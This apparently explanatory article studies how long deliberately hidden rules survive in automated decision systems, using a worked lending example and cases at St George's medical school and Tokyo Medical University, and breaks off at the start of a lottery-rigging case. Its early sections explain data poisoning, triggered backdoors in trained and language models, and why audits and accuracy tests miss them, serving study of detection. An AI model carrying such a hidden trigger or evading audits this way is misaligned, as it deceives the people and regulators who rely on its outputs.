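# How long deliberately planted rules survive undetected in automated decision systems

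## What a planted rule is and how its survival is measured

A planted rule is a criterion that someone deliberately puts into an automated decision system and hides from the people who rely on the system's results. Investigators have found planted rules in systems that screen job applicants, draw lottery numbers, control car engines and give doctors advice. Some of these rules ran for years despite oversight by auditors and regulators. The records of these cases can be used to study how long planted rules last and how they are discovered.

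Suppose a lender receives 20,000 loan applications a year and passes each one through a program that adds up points for income, savings and repayment history. Applicants who score 600 or more get the loan. A programmer then adds a line that subtracts 40 points if the applicant's postcode begins with K7. An applicant from K7 who would have scored 630 now scores 590 and receives a refusal letter that looks like any other.

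The extra line is one small part of a decision pipeline, the chain of data, software and people that turns an input, such as an application form, into a decision. At the lender, the pipeline includes the clerk who types in the form, a table of facts about each area, the scoring program with its settings, and the officer who signs the letters. Any of these people might notice the rule, but most of them see only their own part of the pipeline.

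### What counts as planted

Suppose instead that K7 applicants did badly because the lender built its formula from twenty years of decisions by loan officers who disliked the area. The bias would then be accidental, since the old pattern carried over without anyone choosing it. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, a law review article, argued that discrimination by algorithm is almost always unintended, which makes its source hard to identify and to explain to a court. Deliberate discrimination involves choices by a person. *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination* separates two of these choices, inferring that someone belongs to a protected group and treating that person worse for it. A lender can infer an applicant's ethnic background from a postcode if most of the people living there share one.

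The approval figures for K7 could be identical whether they resulted from old data or from a rule planted by a programmer with a grudge. Evidence that someone chose to plant a rule tends to come from emails, edit histories and testimony.

A published policy is not a planted rule either, however harsh it is. If the lender printed the 40-point deduction on its application form, the line of code would be the same and might well be illegal, but nobody would be mistaken about what the score measured. A rule can be hidden from some people and known to others, so in each case it matters whether the applicants, the lender's own managers, a regulator or the investors who buy the loans knew about it. A planted rule doesn't have to be harmful or illegal, so a line that secretly gives 40 extra points to the programmer's cousin also counts.

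An insider is a person with authorised access to the system, acting alone or on orders from above. The programmer may have added the line out of a private grudge, or the head of lending may have told her to add it because K7 loans lost money and an open exclusion would have brought in the regulator. Real cases range from a rule planted by a lone insider to one that management orders and hides from outsiders. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI models, describes both ends of this range. Junior engineers work directly on the training process and attract little notice. Executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews that might catch them.

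Where a case falls on that range affects who could find the rule. A lone programmer has to get her line past every colleague who reads the code. The head of lending has less to fear from internal checks, though more people know the secret and any of them may talk. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), offers a rough analogy. It covers 2,402 cases of people enriching themselves at their employer's expense. The median time to detection was 8 months for ordinary employees, 14 for managers and 23 for owners and executives. It was 12 months whether there was one perpetrator, two, or three or more.

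### Where a rule can sit

The programmer could have planted the 40-point deduction elsewhere. Any reviewer who compares the old and new versions of the code can see an added line. If the program instead reads each postcode's deduction from a configuration file, where every area is set to zero, she could change K7's zero to 40 without touching the code. She could also leave the code and the configuration file alone and raise K7's recorded default rate in the table of area data.

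If the lender has replaced its points formula with a model trained on past loans, she can relabel repaid K7 loans as defaults before training starts, and the model will learn to mark K7 down. This is called data poisoning, which means planting a behaviour in a model by tampering with its training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats control of the training data, of the source code and of the model's parameters as separate capabilities, and an insider may have one without the others. Finally, if a language model reads the applications, she could plant the rule by adding a sentence to its system prompt, the instructions that the lender places ahead of each application.

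Tampering leaves different traces in each of these places. Banerjee and Aarne note that security tools can flag a change to code, whereas poisoned data leaves no obvious trace in the finished model. Crude tampering with a model's parameters is easier to spot than poisoned data, because developers save snapshots during training and record the error at each one, so a sudden loss of quality stands out. Banerjee and Aarne recommend using checksums, short codes computed from a file that change when the file does, to catch someone replacing the whole model.

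A reader can find a postcode rule in an ordinary program by going through the code line by line. This doesn't work for a trained model, which consists of some ordinary code plus its weights, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes as large tables of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the outputs fit the examples. The penalty for K7 may then lie in small shifts across thousands of weights that also handle income and savings, with no entry that reads "K7, minus 40". Researchers have spent years trying to work out how the parts of such models work together, but two leading teams have recently stopped treating that as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving particular problems directly. *Interpretability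 team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards safety work likely to produce results within 18 months. For now, an auditor can have every weight in a model and still not know its rules, so he has to work from its behaviour or from partial measurements of what happens inside it.

### Broad rules, narrow rules and two ways to test

The K7 line is a broad rule, meaning that it affects a large share of cases and so shifts overall results. Suppose 4,000 of the 20,000 applicants live in K7, the lender used to approve 60 percent of applicants both there and elsewhere, and 15 percent of K7 applicants (600 people) score between 600 and 639. The line rejects those 600 people, which lowers the approval rate in K7 from 60 to 45 percent and the lender's overall rate from 60 to 57 percent.

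Suppose the programmer adds a condition so that the deduction applies only if the amount requested also ends in 37. Two applicants a year meet both conditions. This is a narrow rule, which acts only on rare inputs or dates and leaves overall results looking normal. Its trigger, the condition that must hold for a planted rule to act, is a K7 address combined with an amount ending in 37. The rule changes the lender's approval rate by at most a hundredth of a percentage point. An auditor who pulls 500 of the year's files at random has about a 5 percent chance of drawing at least one of the two applicants' files.

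A backdoor is a planted behaviour that a trained model shows only when a trigger is present. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys its loan model from a dishonest supplier. The supplier can get any customer approved by making tiny changes to the application, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount. The bank tests the model's accuracy on applications held back from training and finds nothing wrong, because the altered inputs almost never arise by chance. The paper also proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a supplier can build the backdoor so that no feasible amount of querying will find an input on which the tampered model and the original disagree.

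That is the worst case, and it takes a skilled cryptographer. Ordinary learned triggers are less exact than triggers written in code. The lender's program responds to 37 but not 38, whereas Microsoft found that partial or garbled versions of a trigger phrase often activate backdoors in language models, which gives a searcher more ways to find them.

Broad rules should be easier to find. Banerjee and Aarne consider consistent political bias the least worrying way to subvert a model, since evaluators can expose it by repeatedly asking about political topics. Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoning which degrades a whole model usually shows up in standard accuracy measures, but that poisoning aimed at a few inputs or at one subpopulation is notoriously hard to defend against. K7 is one such subpopulation. Anyone who tabulates approvals by postcode will see the 15-point drop, but the lender's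 total falls by only three points, which a bad year could explain.

A paired test runs the same case twice with one attribute changed and compares the results. For example, a tester submits an application with a K7 address, then the same figures with an address across the river, and gets scores of 590 and 630. The gap proves that the address affects the score, but not that anybody planned it, since an accidental bias would also produce one. The test misses the narrow version of the rule unless the tester happens to ask for an amount ending in 37.

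Replay means re-running a past decision under its original conditions to see whether the result can be reproduced or predicted. Suppose a lender re-runs an application it refused last March, using the approved program and that day's settings, and gets a score of 630 instead of the recorded 590. Something other than the approved program made the decision. This use of replay requires a clean copy of the program, because a tampered copy would give 590 again and hide the problem. If the rule acts only on certain dates, the tester also has to set the clock back. For a process that should be random, however, being able to predict the outcome by re-running it shows that it was not random.

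### How rules come to light

A detection route is the event or method that leads to exposure. The lender's rule might come out through a tip from a colleague, a complaint from a refused applicant, a code review or an outside audit. A journalist might find it by running paired tests, or a statistician by comparing approval rates across postcodes. Someone could also find it by luck, such as a new contractor rewriting the program or police searching the programmer's laptop while investigating her for something else.

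In ACFE's fraud cases, tips accounted for 43 percent of detections, internal audit for 15 percent and management review for 13 percent. Employees supplied more than half of the tips. Frauds caught by surveillance or monitoring had run for a median of 6 months, compared with 12 months for those revealed by a tip and 24 months for those the police reported to the organisation. Monitoring might not have caught the slow cases sooner, because different routes may catch different kinds of fraud, and the sample contains only frauds that somebody caught. Embezzlement also tends to leave a shortfall in the accounts, which the K7 rule does not, so the detection shares for planted rules could be quite different.

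### Five dates

The lender's rule has several possible survival times, depending on which of five dates one picks.

| Date | What it marks | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | Someone puts the rule into the pipeline | 1 March 2019: the programmer writes the line |
| First effect | The rule first acts on a real decision | 1 June 2019: the new version goes live |
| First recorded warning | Someone outside the secret puts a sign of trouble in writing | 1 February 2021: a branch manager emails head office about good K7 customers who keep getting refusals |
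| Exposure | People who rely on the results, or an authority acting for them, learn that a hidden rule exists | 1 June 2023: a former colleague tells the regulator |
| Mechanism confirmed | Someone establishes how the rule works | 1 December 2023: an outside expert finds the line |

Survival time runs from the rule's first effect to its exposure, which is four years in this case. Counting from the writing of the line to the expert's discovery gives four years and nine months. Stopping at the branch manager's email gives 20 months, the time the rule escaped all notice. All three figures are correct. The 28 months between the email and the regulator's involvement depended more on how head office handled a warning than on how well the programmer hid her line.

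The choice of endpoint matters when comparing figures from different sources. ACFE counts up to detection and finds a median of 12 months, with a third of frauds caught within six months and 5 percent lasting more than five years. If an internal auditor had found the K7 line in 2021 and the head of lending had ordered him to keep quiet, a count up to detection would end that year, but survival time would continue because the applicants and the regulator still trusted the scores.

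Some cases will not fit the five dates neatly. A narrow rule may first take effect years after it was planted, because its trigger did not occur sooner. A rule can also stop acting before anyone exposes it. If the lender had retired the program in June 2022, the line would have acted for three years and stayed secret for four. Documents often give only a year. A rule that took effect "in 2015" and came to light "in 2018" may have survived for anywhere from just over two years to almost four.

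## An admissions program in London that marked down women and minorities, 1982–1986

In the 1980s St George's Hospital Medical School in London had about 2,000 applicants a year for 150 places. *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), reported that about a quarter of applicants got an interview and roughly 70 percent of those received an offer. On these figures, the school rejected some 1,500 people a year on the written form alone and about 150 after an interview.

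Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, was one of the assessors who read the forms, and in the 1970s he began writing a program to do the job. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he mainly wanted to save time. He also hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors.

The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's Race Relations Act, later investigated the program, and its 1988 report is the primary record of the case. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) quotes the Commission's account that Franglen observed the selectors' decisions over a number of years and adjusted the program to fit them. He included academic performance and "all criteria considered relevant in the selection of students".

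In 1979 the school had both the program and its human assessors grade that year's applicants. IEEE Spectrum reports that the gradings agreed in 90 to 95 percent of cases, whereas Lowry and Macpherson give the figure as a correlation. The result persuaded the school's administrators, and by 1982 the program did all the initial screening. Because the trial judged the program by how closely it matched the assessors, it could not have exposed a bias that both shared.

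### What a name cost

Applicants used a national form from the Universities Central Council on Admissions (UCCA), which had no question about race. The program nevertheless sorted them into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian", using surname and place of birth. Staab, Stalla-Bourdillon and Carmichael write in *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases* (2016) that the program made this deduction itself. But Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school who later saw the program in use, recalls on-screen questions about the applicant's sex and ethnicity. That suggests an operator read each form and typed in the answers. If so, at least one employee routinely classified applicants by race.

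IEEE Spectrum reports that the Commission found a non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score, and that women lost three points on average. Collier remembers a scale on which higher scores were worse. In his account, an application scored 19, enough for an interview, when the operator entered the applicant as a white man, and 37, a rejection, when the operator entered a non-white woman.

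The gap between Collier's two scores is 18 points, the sum of 15 and three, so both accounts probably describe the same penalties. They differ on whether a penalty lowered the score or raised it. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, who draw on the Commission's report, write of "negative weightings", which could mean either points taken off or weights that counted against the applicant whichever way the scale ran. Collier was present, but he was writing more than thirty years later. The direction remains unsettled, but the effect on applicants was the same in both versions.

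Lowry and Macpherson write that up to 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. Younge (1995), in the *Times Higher Education* article *Figure it out*, gives 60 as the number of non-Caucasian candidates alone who may have been harmed in one year. Sixty is 3 percent of the applicants and equivalent to 12 percent of the roughly 500 who got interviews. At the school's usual rate of offers, 60 more interviews would have produced about 42 offers.

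### Why the student body raised no alarm

The program penalised every woman and everyone it classed as non-Caucasian, and a rule that broad ought to show up in overall results. But St George's seemed to have a higher share of minority students than most neighbouring schools. Lowry and Macpherson note that 12 percent of its students had non-European-sounding names, against 5 percent at Westminster Medical School.

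The rule was hard to detect from the overall figures, partly because there was a second way into the school. British universities fill places still open after the summer exam results through a process called clearing. Younge explains that non-Caucasian candidates whom the program had marked down went on to get the grades and entered that way, so they were still counted in the school's totals. Among non-Caucasian entrants, 37 percent came through clearing, compared with 11 percent of Caucasian entrants. Anyone who had split the entrants by route would have seen the difference, but the school did no ethnic monitoring at the time.

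The totals also left out how many people from each group had applied. A school where 12 percent of students come from minorities may be treating minority applicants well or badly, depending on whether they make up 10 percent of its applicants or 25 percent. Nobody could check this share because UCCA did not record race. *The selection of medical students at British universities in 1996 and 1997* (CHMS, 1998), a report for the Council of Heads of Medical Schools, criticises mid-1980s claims of discrimination for the same reason. The claims relied on comparisons of the students at different schools, and on the false assumption that women and minorities had applied to all of them in similar proportions.

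The timing of the data weakened the comparison further. The 12 percent came from a survey by Collier and a colleague, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, of names on the final examination lists for 1982 to 1984. Those students had entered the five-year course in the late 1970s, when people still read the forms, so the school could have learned little about the program even from a low figure. Collier recalls that shortly before the discovery, he and Burke published an article accusing several of London's other medical schools of racist and sexist selection, without knowing that their own school was doing the same by computer.

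### Who could have stopped it

Several people at the school could have found the rule or acted on it before 1986. According to Collier, a senior committee reviewed the program, penalties included, before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. IEEE Spectrum describes a later internal review, held after some staff grew worried about the lack of diversity among successful applicants. The reviewers noticed that name and place of birth affected the score, but Franglen assured them that these rules came from past admissions data and would have only a marginal effect.

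The school's defence is hard to reconcile with that. Younge reports that St George's denied any knowledge of the racial element, and that nobody had raised it with the school when the program came up for review. The Commission's criticism, as Lowry and Macpherson summarise it, was that many staff did not know what the program contained, and that those who did know failed to report the bias.

The clearest warning came in 1984, about two years before the program stopped running, when a junior administrator named William Evans told his line manager that it discriminated. According to a confidential internal memo that Collier quotes, the manager told Evans to keep the matter confidential, "lest Dr Collier should hear of it", because Collier had a known interest in racial questions. The manager also doubted that Collier would have followed the right procedures.

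Meanwhile, Collier noticed a handwritten number on each form when he interviewed applicants, and he guessed that it was a score used to decide who got an interview. He wrote four letters to the dean, Richard West, asking how the school selected its students. He got one reply, which did not address his concern. West told him in a corridor that he would not understand the computer program and that everything was under close review.

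### One application, scored twice

In November 1986 Collier happened to walk past an open office door and saw Evans entering applications. Evans invited him in. Collier noticed questions about sex and ethnicity on the screen and asked Evans to mark the current applicant as male and Caucasian. The program gave a score of 19. When Evans changed the entry to female and non-Caucasian at Collier's request, the score became 37. Evans said that the first version would get an interview and the second would not, and that he had known about the program for years.

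This was close to a paired test, but Collier changed two attributes at once, so the result alone could not show how much of the 18-point gap came from race and how much from sex. Evans said that the program weighed much more heavily against non-Caucasian applicants than against women, which agrees with the Commission's figures of 15 points and three for the respective penalties. A single comparison was enough because the penalties were large and the program always gave the same score for the same entries, whereas a weak rule can take many pairs to find.

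Franglen then came into the room and asked what Collier was doing. Collier told him that the program was illegal and had to stop. By Collier's account, Franglen answered, "It used to be worse."

The next day Collier and Burke wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, sent a copy to the Equal Opportunities Commission, and delivered another to the dean. IEEE Spectrum instead reports that the two lecturers acted after hearing about the internal review. Collier's account deserves more weight on this point because he took part. In both accounts, the program was exposed because insiders reported it. No regulator or outside auditor had been looking at the program, and the two men had no official role in checking it.

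The rule survived for about four years, from 1982, when the program did all the screening, to the letter in late 1986. It could have survived longer, because Lowry and Macpherson write that the program was doing all the initial selection "by 1982", which leaves open partial use before then. If it affected real decisions as early as 1979, the rule survived for seven years. The school had Evans's warning for roughly the last two years.

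### What followed

The Commission found that the school had practised racial and sexual discrimination. It could have served a non-discrimination notice, a formal order under the Race Relations Act, but chose not to. Lowry and Macpherson report that St George's cooperated fully, tried to contact people who might have suffered and offered places to three applicants it had turned down. Three places is few compared with the estimated loss of up to 60 interviews a year. Younge writes that the school scrapped the program after the Commission's report, whereas Collier says it was used for four years, which would mean it ended in 1986.

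The Commission also recommended that everyone who takes part in selection at other schools should find out what a selection program contains, and that no one should have sole responsibility for any stage. It asked for a question on racial origin on the UCCA form, so that schools could compare the people they accepted with the people who had applied. National monitoring of home applicants by race began in 1990.

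Collier writes that most of his colleagues ostracised him after the disclosure. People told him that he had brought the school into disrepute, that it would now fill up with poor-quality minority students, and that he had forfeited any chance of a professorship. Burke predicted that colleagues would treat him less harshly than Collier, because they would see Collier as a traitor to the school's "white tribe", to which Burke had never belonged. The school did make Collier a professor several years later, and he received a public apology some time after that.

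### Whether a copied bias counts as planted

Many accounts of the case treat it as an accident. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected bias already in the system. Staab and colleagues call the bias unconscious and therefore unintentional. In the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving automated systems, a machine-made label in the entry *Incident 43* classifies the intent as "Unintentional". *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) presents the case as one of biased training data, with the program learning from old admission files which characteristics went with getting in. If that is right, St George's is not a case of a planted rule and belongs with the lender whose formula picks up a prejudice from old loan decisions.

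The objection is partly right. The prejudice did come from the selectors, and there is no sign that Franglen wrote the program to keep anyone out. But the penalties did not get into the program the way correlations get into a model from training data. In a trained model, an automated process finds the correlations, and the developer may never learn that one of them tracks race. Franglen studied the decisions himself and adjusted the program by hand. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius draw this contrast, writing that the programmer "consciously added gender and ethnicity to a program to mimic human decisions". The form did not ask about race, so someone had to create the category, decide how to fill it and give it a weight.

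The program would have reproduced the great majority of the panel's choices even without the weights against women and minorities. If those weights denied 60 people an interview and 60 others took their places, they changed 120 of 2,000 decisions, or 6 percent. Removing them would therefore have lowered the program's agreement with the panel by at most six percentage points. Franglen's assurance to the internal reviewers that the effect was marginal suggests that he knew about the weights and thought them tolerable, as does his remark to Collier.

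Putting the bias into a program also made it much easier to prove. The CHMS report describes a study of applicants to British medical schools for entry in 1986. At every level of exam results, non-white applicants were less likely to get in than white ones. The researchers could not call this discrimination in the technical sense, because the groups might have differed in some unmeasured way, such as motivation. At St George's the accusation was, in the report's words, "readily proven", because the selection process was written in program code. Unlike a human selector, a program can judge the same application again under a different name without remembering the first judgment.

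A planted rule also has to be hidden from the people who rely on the results. Applicants and many of the staff did not know about the penalties. For the first two years, though, that may have been because few people asked what the program contained and Franglen had no reason to mention it. The 1984 memo is firmer evidence of concealment because it records a manager choosing to keep the problem from someone who would have acted on it. If only proven concealment counts, the planted rule at St George's lasted about two years instead of four.

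## Exam scores adjusted by sex at Tokyo Medical University, 2006–2018

At Tokyo Medical University, a private medical school, a computer program changed applicants' essay marks according to their sex and how many times they had applied. The published admissions rules did not mention this. There is much less doubt that the penalties were hidden here than at St George's, where the extent of concealment is debatable. The program ran for thirteen admissions rounds, from early 2006 to 2018, and the rule survived for about twelve and a half years. It came to light because the authorities arrested a government official over a bribe.

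### What happened to an essay mark

About 120 students a year enter the medical course, most of them through a general exam in two stages. Applicants first take a written test in four subjects, worth 400 points. Those who do well enough reach the second stage, where they write an essay marked out of 100 and attend an interview. The university also considers the written test, an aptitude test and school records in its final decision. In 2018, 2,614 people took the written test, 451 reached the second stage and 171 passed it.

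After the arrest, three lawyers investigated the exam for the university and reported in August 2018. Japan's education ministry summarised their findings in *Results of the Emergency Survey on Fair Admissions to Medical Schools* (2018). According to that summary, the program that year multiplied every essay mark by 0.8 and then added points to some.

| Applicant | Points added | An essay marked 60 becomes |
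|---|---|---|
| Man, first to third attempt | 20 | 68 |
| Man, fourth attempt | 10 | 58 |
| Man, fifth or later attempt | 0 | 48 |
| Woman, any attempt | 0 | 48 |

The university multiplied every applicant's essay mark by 0.8, then added 20 points for first-time male applicants. A woman therefore needed an essay mark 25 points higher than a first-time male applicant's to finish level with him. If examiners gave her full marks, she finished on 80, the same as a first-time man whose essay they had marked at 75. Reducing everyone's mark left room for the bonus. Without the reduction, a first-time man with an essay mark above 80 would have finished with more than 100 points out of 100, which somebody might have questioned.

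Everyone at the second stage had already done well in the written test, so their totals were probably close together. Although twenty points is small compared with the 400 available in that test, even a few points could move an applicant a long way down the list.

New Straits Times (2020), citing the Kyodo news agency, reported that the university wanted fewer women because it believed they tended to resign or take long leave after marrying or having children. It marked down men who had failed the entrance exam before because they were more likely to fail the national licensing exam, which would hurt its reputation. According to Rappler (2018), the university aimed to keep women at around 30 percent of the student body.

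### The program and the favours

The Japan University Accreditation Association (JUAA) ran its own investigation in late 2018. *Findings on Improper Admissions at Tokyo Medical University* (JUAA, 2018) drew on the lawyers' report, a later report by an outside committee and interviews at the university. JUAA found that the essay adjustment was programmed in advance and ran before the admissions committee saw any marks. It dated the system to the 2006 exam, but the lawyers wrote "at least" since 2006, so the practice may be older.

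Only the academic affairs office managed the score data. The admissions committee chose the successful applicants from lists that the program had already altered, and then the professors' meeting approved the choice. The lawyers concluded that the professors at that meeting had apparently stopped seeing applicants' scores at some point after 1996.

Separately, the same office raised favoured applicants' written test scores by hand. Staff did this after the computer had totalled and ranked the results, on the orders of the university's chairman and president. In 2017 they added between 8 and 45 points for each of 13 applicants, and in 2018 they raised the scores of six. The lawyers listed pressure from the alumni association among the causes of the misconduct.

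Each favour required one person to name an applicant and another to change a score, while the essay program could process thousands of applicants without anyone making a decision about each one. The program also applied to every woman who reached the second stage, whereas changing six scores among 2,614 would hardly affect the pass rates.

Many early press reports said that women's marks were cut in the written test. Greg Wheeler of Sapporo Medical University repeated this in a journal article, then published a *Correction* (2019) stating that the cut was in the essay. He also withdrew his suggestion that interviewers might have marked women down, having found no sign of it. Because the cut was in the essay, an auditor who re-marked every answer sheet from the written test could have caught the favours but would have missed the cut to women's marks.

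### What the pass rates could have revealed

The university published the number of men and women who passed each stage of the 2018 general exam. At the second stage, where the university applied the essay rule, 141 of 303 men (46.5 percent) and 30 of 148 women (20.3 percent) passed. Had both sexes passed at the same rate, the 171 successful applicants would have included about 115 men and 56 women.

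The gap is 26.3 percentage points, and its standard error, the amount it would typically vary by chance alone, is about 4.9 points. A gap of 5.4 standard errors would occur by chance in fewer than one in ten million exams.

This is a strong reason to investigate, but it does not prove that anyone planted a rule. The men may have had higher marks on the written test, which also counted towards the final decision. Or the essay markers and interviewers may have preferred men, without any adjustment by computer. A gap can have other causes, since men passed the written test at a rate of 19.0 percent and women at 14.5 percent, a difference of 2.9 standard errors, yet the lawyers reported no adjustment for sex at that stage. The six scores raised by hand are too few to account for that difference.

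An outsider would have found the adjustment harder to detect in the results from earlier years. The ministry collected six years of pass rates, covering every route into the medical course. The last column of this table is calculated from the ministry's counts, and a minus sign means women did better.

| Exam | Men who passed | Women who passed | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 133 of 1,985 (6.7%) | 89 of 1,261 (7.1%) | −0.4 |
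| 2014 | 186 of 2,245 (8.3%) | 77 of 1,391 (5.5%) | 3.1 |
| 2015 | 146 of 2,509 (5.8%) | 94 of 1,546 (6.1%) | −0.3 |
| 2016 | 156 of 2,643 (5.9%) | 76 of 1,638 (4.6%) | 1.8 |
| 2017 | 116 of 2,198 (5.3%) | 91 of 1,606 (5.7%) | −0.5 |
| 2018 | 198 of 2,191 (9.0%) | 43 of 1,478 (2.9%) | 7.3 |

Women had the higher pass rate in three of these six years, even though the rule was in effect throughout. Across the five exams before 2018, 6.4 percent of men and 5.7 percent of women passed, a gap of 1.8 standard errors, which most statisticians would attribute to chance. In 2017 the university looked like one of the better places for a woman to apply, because women made up 44 percent of its successful applicants, compared with 36 percent at all Japanese medical schools.

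Part of the explanation is that the totals mix the general exam with other routes, such as recommendation by a high school. Newspaper figures that appear to cover only the general exam show men ahead every year from 2010. The women who applied may also have been stronger candidates than the men, in which case even equal pass rates would be a sign of unfair treatment. The published formula is for 2018, and the bonus for men may have been smaller in some earlier years.

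Comparing the university with other schools would not have helped much to reveal the adjustment either. In 2018 its male pass rate was 3.1 times its female rate, the highest ratio in the country, but over the six years combined the ratio was 1.29, and thirteen other medical schools had a higher one.

Each woman's essay mark on the committee's list was exactly four-fifths of the mark her examiner had given, so comparing the list with a handful of original mark sheets would have quickly exposed the pattern. Changing an applicant's sex in the program and running it again would also have revealed it. Outsiders could do neither, because the academic affairs office kept the score data to itself and an applicant could not sit the same exam as both a man and a woman.

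### Two reviews that found nothing

JUAA reviewed the university twice while the rule was in use, and passed it both times. JUAA's *Accreditation Results for Tokyo Medical University* (2014) covers a review held in 2010. The reviewers read documents, spent a day at the main campus and talked to students. On admissions to the medical course, they checked that student numbers matched the number of places and that the application guide and website stated the admissions policy clearly. The university submitted its rule books, application guides and accounts, among other documents, but the list contains no applicants' scores.

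The reviewers considered the position of women only among the staff, and found that women held fewer senior clinical posts than the university's target called for. They also reported that the university had an internal whistleblowing desk and ran it properly.

For the second review, which took place in 2017, the university submitted a self-evaluation stating that it ran admissions properly and that its routine auditing worked effectively. This account came either from the people who were rigging the selection process or from colleagues who did not know about it. JUAA's *Accreditation Results for Tokyo Medical University* (2018), published in March 2018, again found that the university met its standards and accredited it until March 2025. The official was arrested about three months later.

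In January 2019 JUAA cancelled the 2017 result and changed it to a fail. JUAA's *Change to the 2017 Accreditation Result for Tokyo Medical University* (2019) cites unfair admissions, poor governance and untrue statements in the university's self-evaluation. The lawyers and the outside committee had already published their findings, so JUAA was penalising the university for a rule that others had found. Similarly, in May 2025 JUAA revised its 2021 verdict on a different institution, Tokyo Women's Medical University. Its notice (2025) cites an outside committee's report that had raised problems with the fairness of admissions for graduates' children.

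JUAA reaccredited Tokyo Medical University from April 2021, after reforms described in its *Re-evaluation Results for Tokyo Medical University* (2021). Three outsiders now audit the exam. The room where staff process the scores has cameras and a vein scanner, and the system logs who opens the data. The whistleblowing rules now cover misconduct by the chairman and other officers, which suggests that an employee who knew about the program could not previously have used the rules to report the people in charge.

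Two of the other reforms would have been less effective against this rule. The people who decide on admissions now see lists showing only exam scores, which makes it harder for them to discriminate but also keeps them from noticing that no woman has an essay mark above 80. The university also now compares pass rates by sex and age every year. Judging by the ministry's totals, this check would have flagged the results in 2014 and 2018 and probably in none of the other four years.

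### How a bribery case exposed the rule

On 4 July 2018 the authorities arrested a senior official of the education ministry. The ministry's *Report on the Case of a Former Senior Official* (2022) sets out the allegation that the university asked him for favourable treatment in a competition for research funding, and in return gave his second son extra points in the 2018 exam and a place. A court convicted him in July 2022 and gave him a suspended sentence of two and a half years, which he appealed.

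The university's lawyers began work the day after the arrest, interviewing staff and going through electronic records. They found that the chairman had added 10 points to the son's written test score. Nobody had given the son individual help with his essay, but the program had adjusted his mark as it did every other applicant's. Anyone who traced his marks from the examiner to the final list would have found the formula.

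The lawyers finished their inquiry in about a month, although investigators had already seized many of the documents. This suggests that the rule was not hard to find for someone with access to the data and a reason to look. The mechanism was exposed and confirmed at almost the same time. At St George's, a junior administrator had warned his manager years earlier. JUAA's report on Tokyo mentions no such warning, although staff in the academic affairs office handled the data every year.

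### The courts on secrecy

A consumer organisation sued the university on behalf of rejected applicants. The Japan Times (2020) reported that the Tokyo District Court ruled that the university had to reimburse women and men who had previously failed the exam, if it had cut their scores in 2017 and 2018. The judge said there was a strong suspicion that the university had acted illegally.

Twenty-eight women brought a separate case, and in September 2022 the same court awarded damages to 27 of them. They had asked for about ¥152 million and received about ¥18 million, or $127,000, according to The Japan Times (2022). *Tokyo Medical University Ordered to Pay ¥18.3 Million* (Jiji Press, 2022) reported that the court set compensation for distress at ¥200,000 for each exam taken, on top of fees and travel costs. Four women who would or might have been admitted received another ¥1 million to ¥1.5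 million each. One plaintiff, a 45-year-old doctor who had taken the exam in 2006, asked whether ¥200,000 was enough to excuse discrimination against women.

The court held that treating women worse because of their sex went against the purpose of Japan's constitution and education law. It also treated the secrecy as a wrong in itself, because the university had deprived women of a free choice of where to apply by not telling them about the adjustment before they took the exam. Even a woman who would have failed under any formula had spent money and used an exam date on a test she might have avoided.

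### Other medical schools

On 10 August 2018, four days after the lawyers reported, the education ministry sent a questionnaire to every medical school in the country. The ministry asked whether the school had ever given particular applicants extra points or treated people differently by sex or age, and whether it had announced this in advance. By 4 September, 81 schools had answered, and none reported adding points for particular applicants.

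The ministry said it would follow up with further questions and visits. Rappler recounts that in December it reported improper practices at 10 of the 81 schools and found that four of them had discriminated against women. One of the ten was Juntendo University, also in Tokyo. Wheeler notes that Juntendo first denied any bias and later admitted changing scores in men's favour, saying that women mature faster mentally and men needed the help. The Japan Times (2022) reported that in May 2022 a court ordered Juntendo to pay 13 women about ¥8 million, in what was believed to be the first ruling of its kind.

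Comparing men's and women's pass rates would have helped identify Juntendo. Over the six years, male applicants there passed at 1.67 times the rate of female applicants, the widest ratio of any school in the survey, and men had the higher rate every year. Used as a general test for hidden rules, however, the comparison would have produced many false alarms. Men had the higher pass rate at 57 of the 81 schools in 2018, but the ministry found discrimination against women at only four.

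The ministry may have missed some schools with similar rules. In 2018, 11.5 percent of men and 9.5 percent of women passed medical school exams nationally. By 2021 the gap had closed, with 13.6 percent of women and 13.5 percent of men passing, according to Times Higher Education's *Women top Japanese medical admissions after discrimination row* (2022). Three years is a short time for women's exam performance to improve that much relative to men's, so some schools the ministry never named may have quietly dropped their rules. Fairer interviews or a change in who applied could also have closed the gap.

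## Lottery draws made predictable by a security director, 2005–2015

The Iowa-based Multi-State Lottery Association runs games and supplies drawing machines for lotteries in more than thirty American states. Eddie Tipton joined it in 2003 and became its security director. He wrote the software that picked the winning numbers and added a rule that let him predict about one draw a year. From 2005 to 2011, his brother Tommy, his best friend Robert Rhodes and several others bought or claimed winning tickets for him.

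Tipton's rule was narrow, unlike the broad penalties at the two medical schools, which affected hundreds of applicants a year. Nobody found his rule while the machines that examiners later took apart were still in use.

### Why the seed gives away the result

Some lotteries draw numbered balls from a drum, while others use a computer. A program always produces the same output from the same input, so computerized draws usually start from an unpredictable number, called the seed. A formula then turns the seed into a string of numbers that look random.

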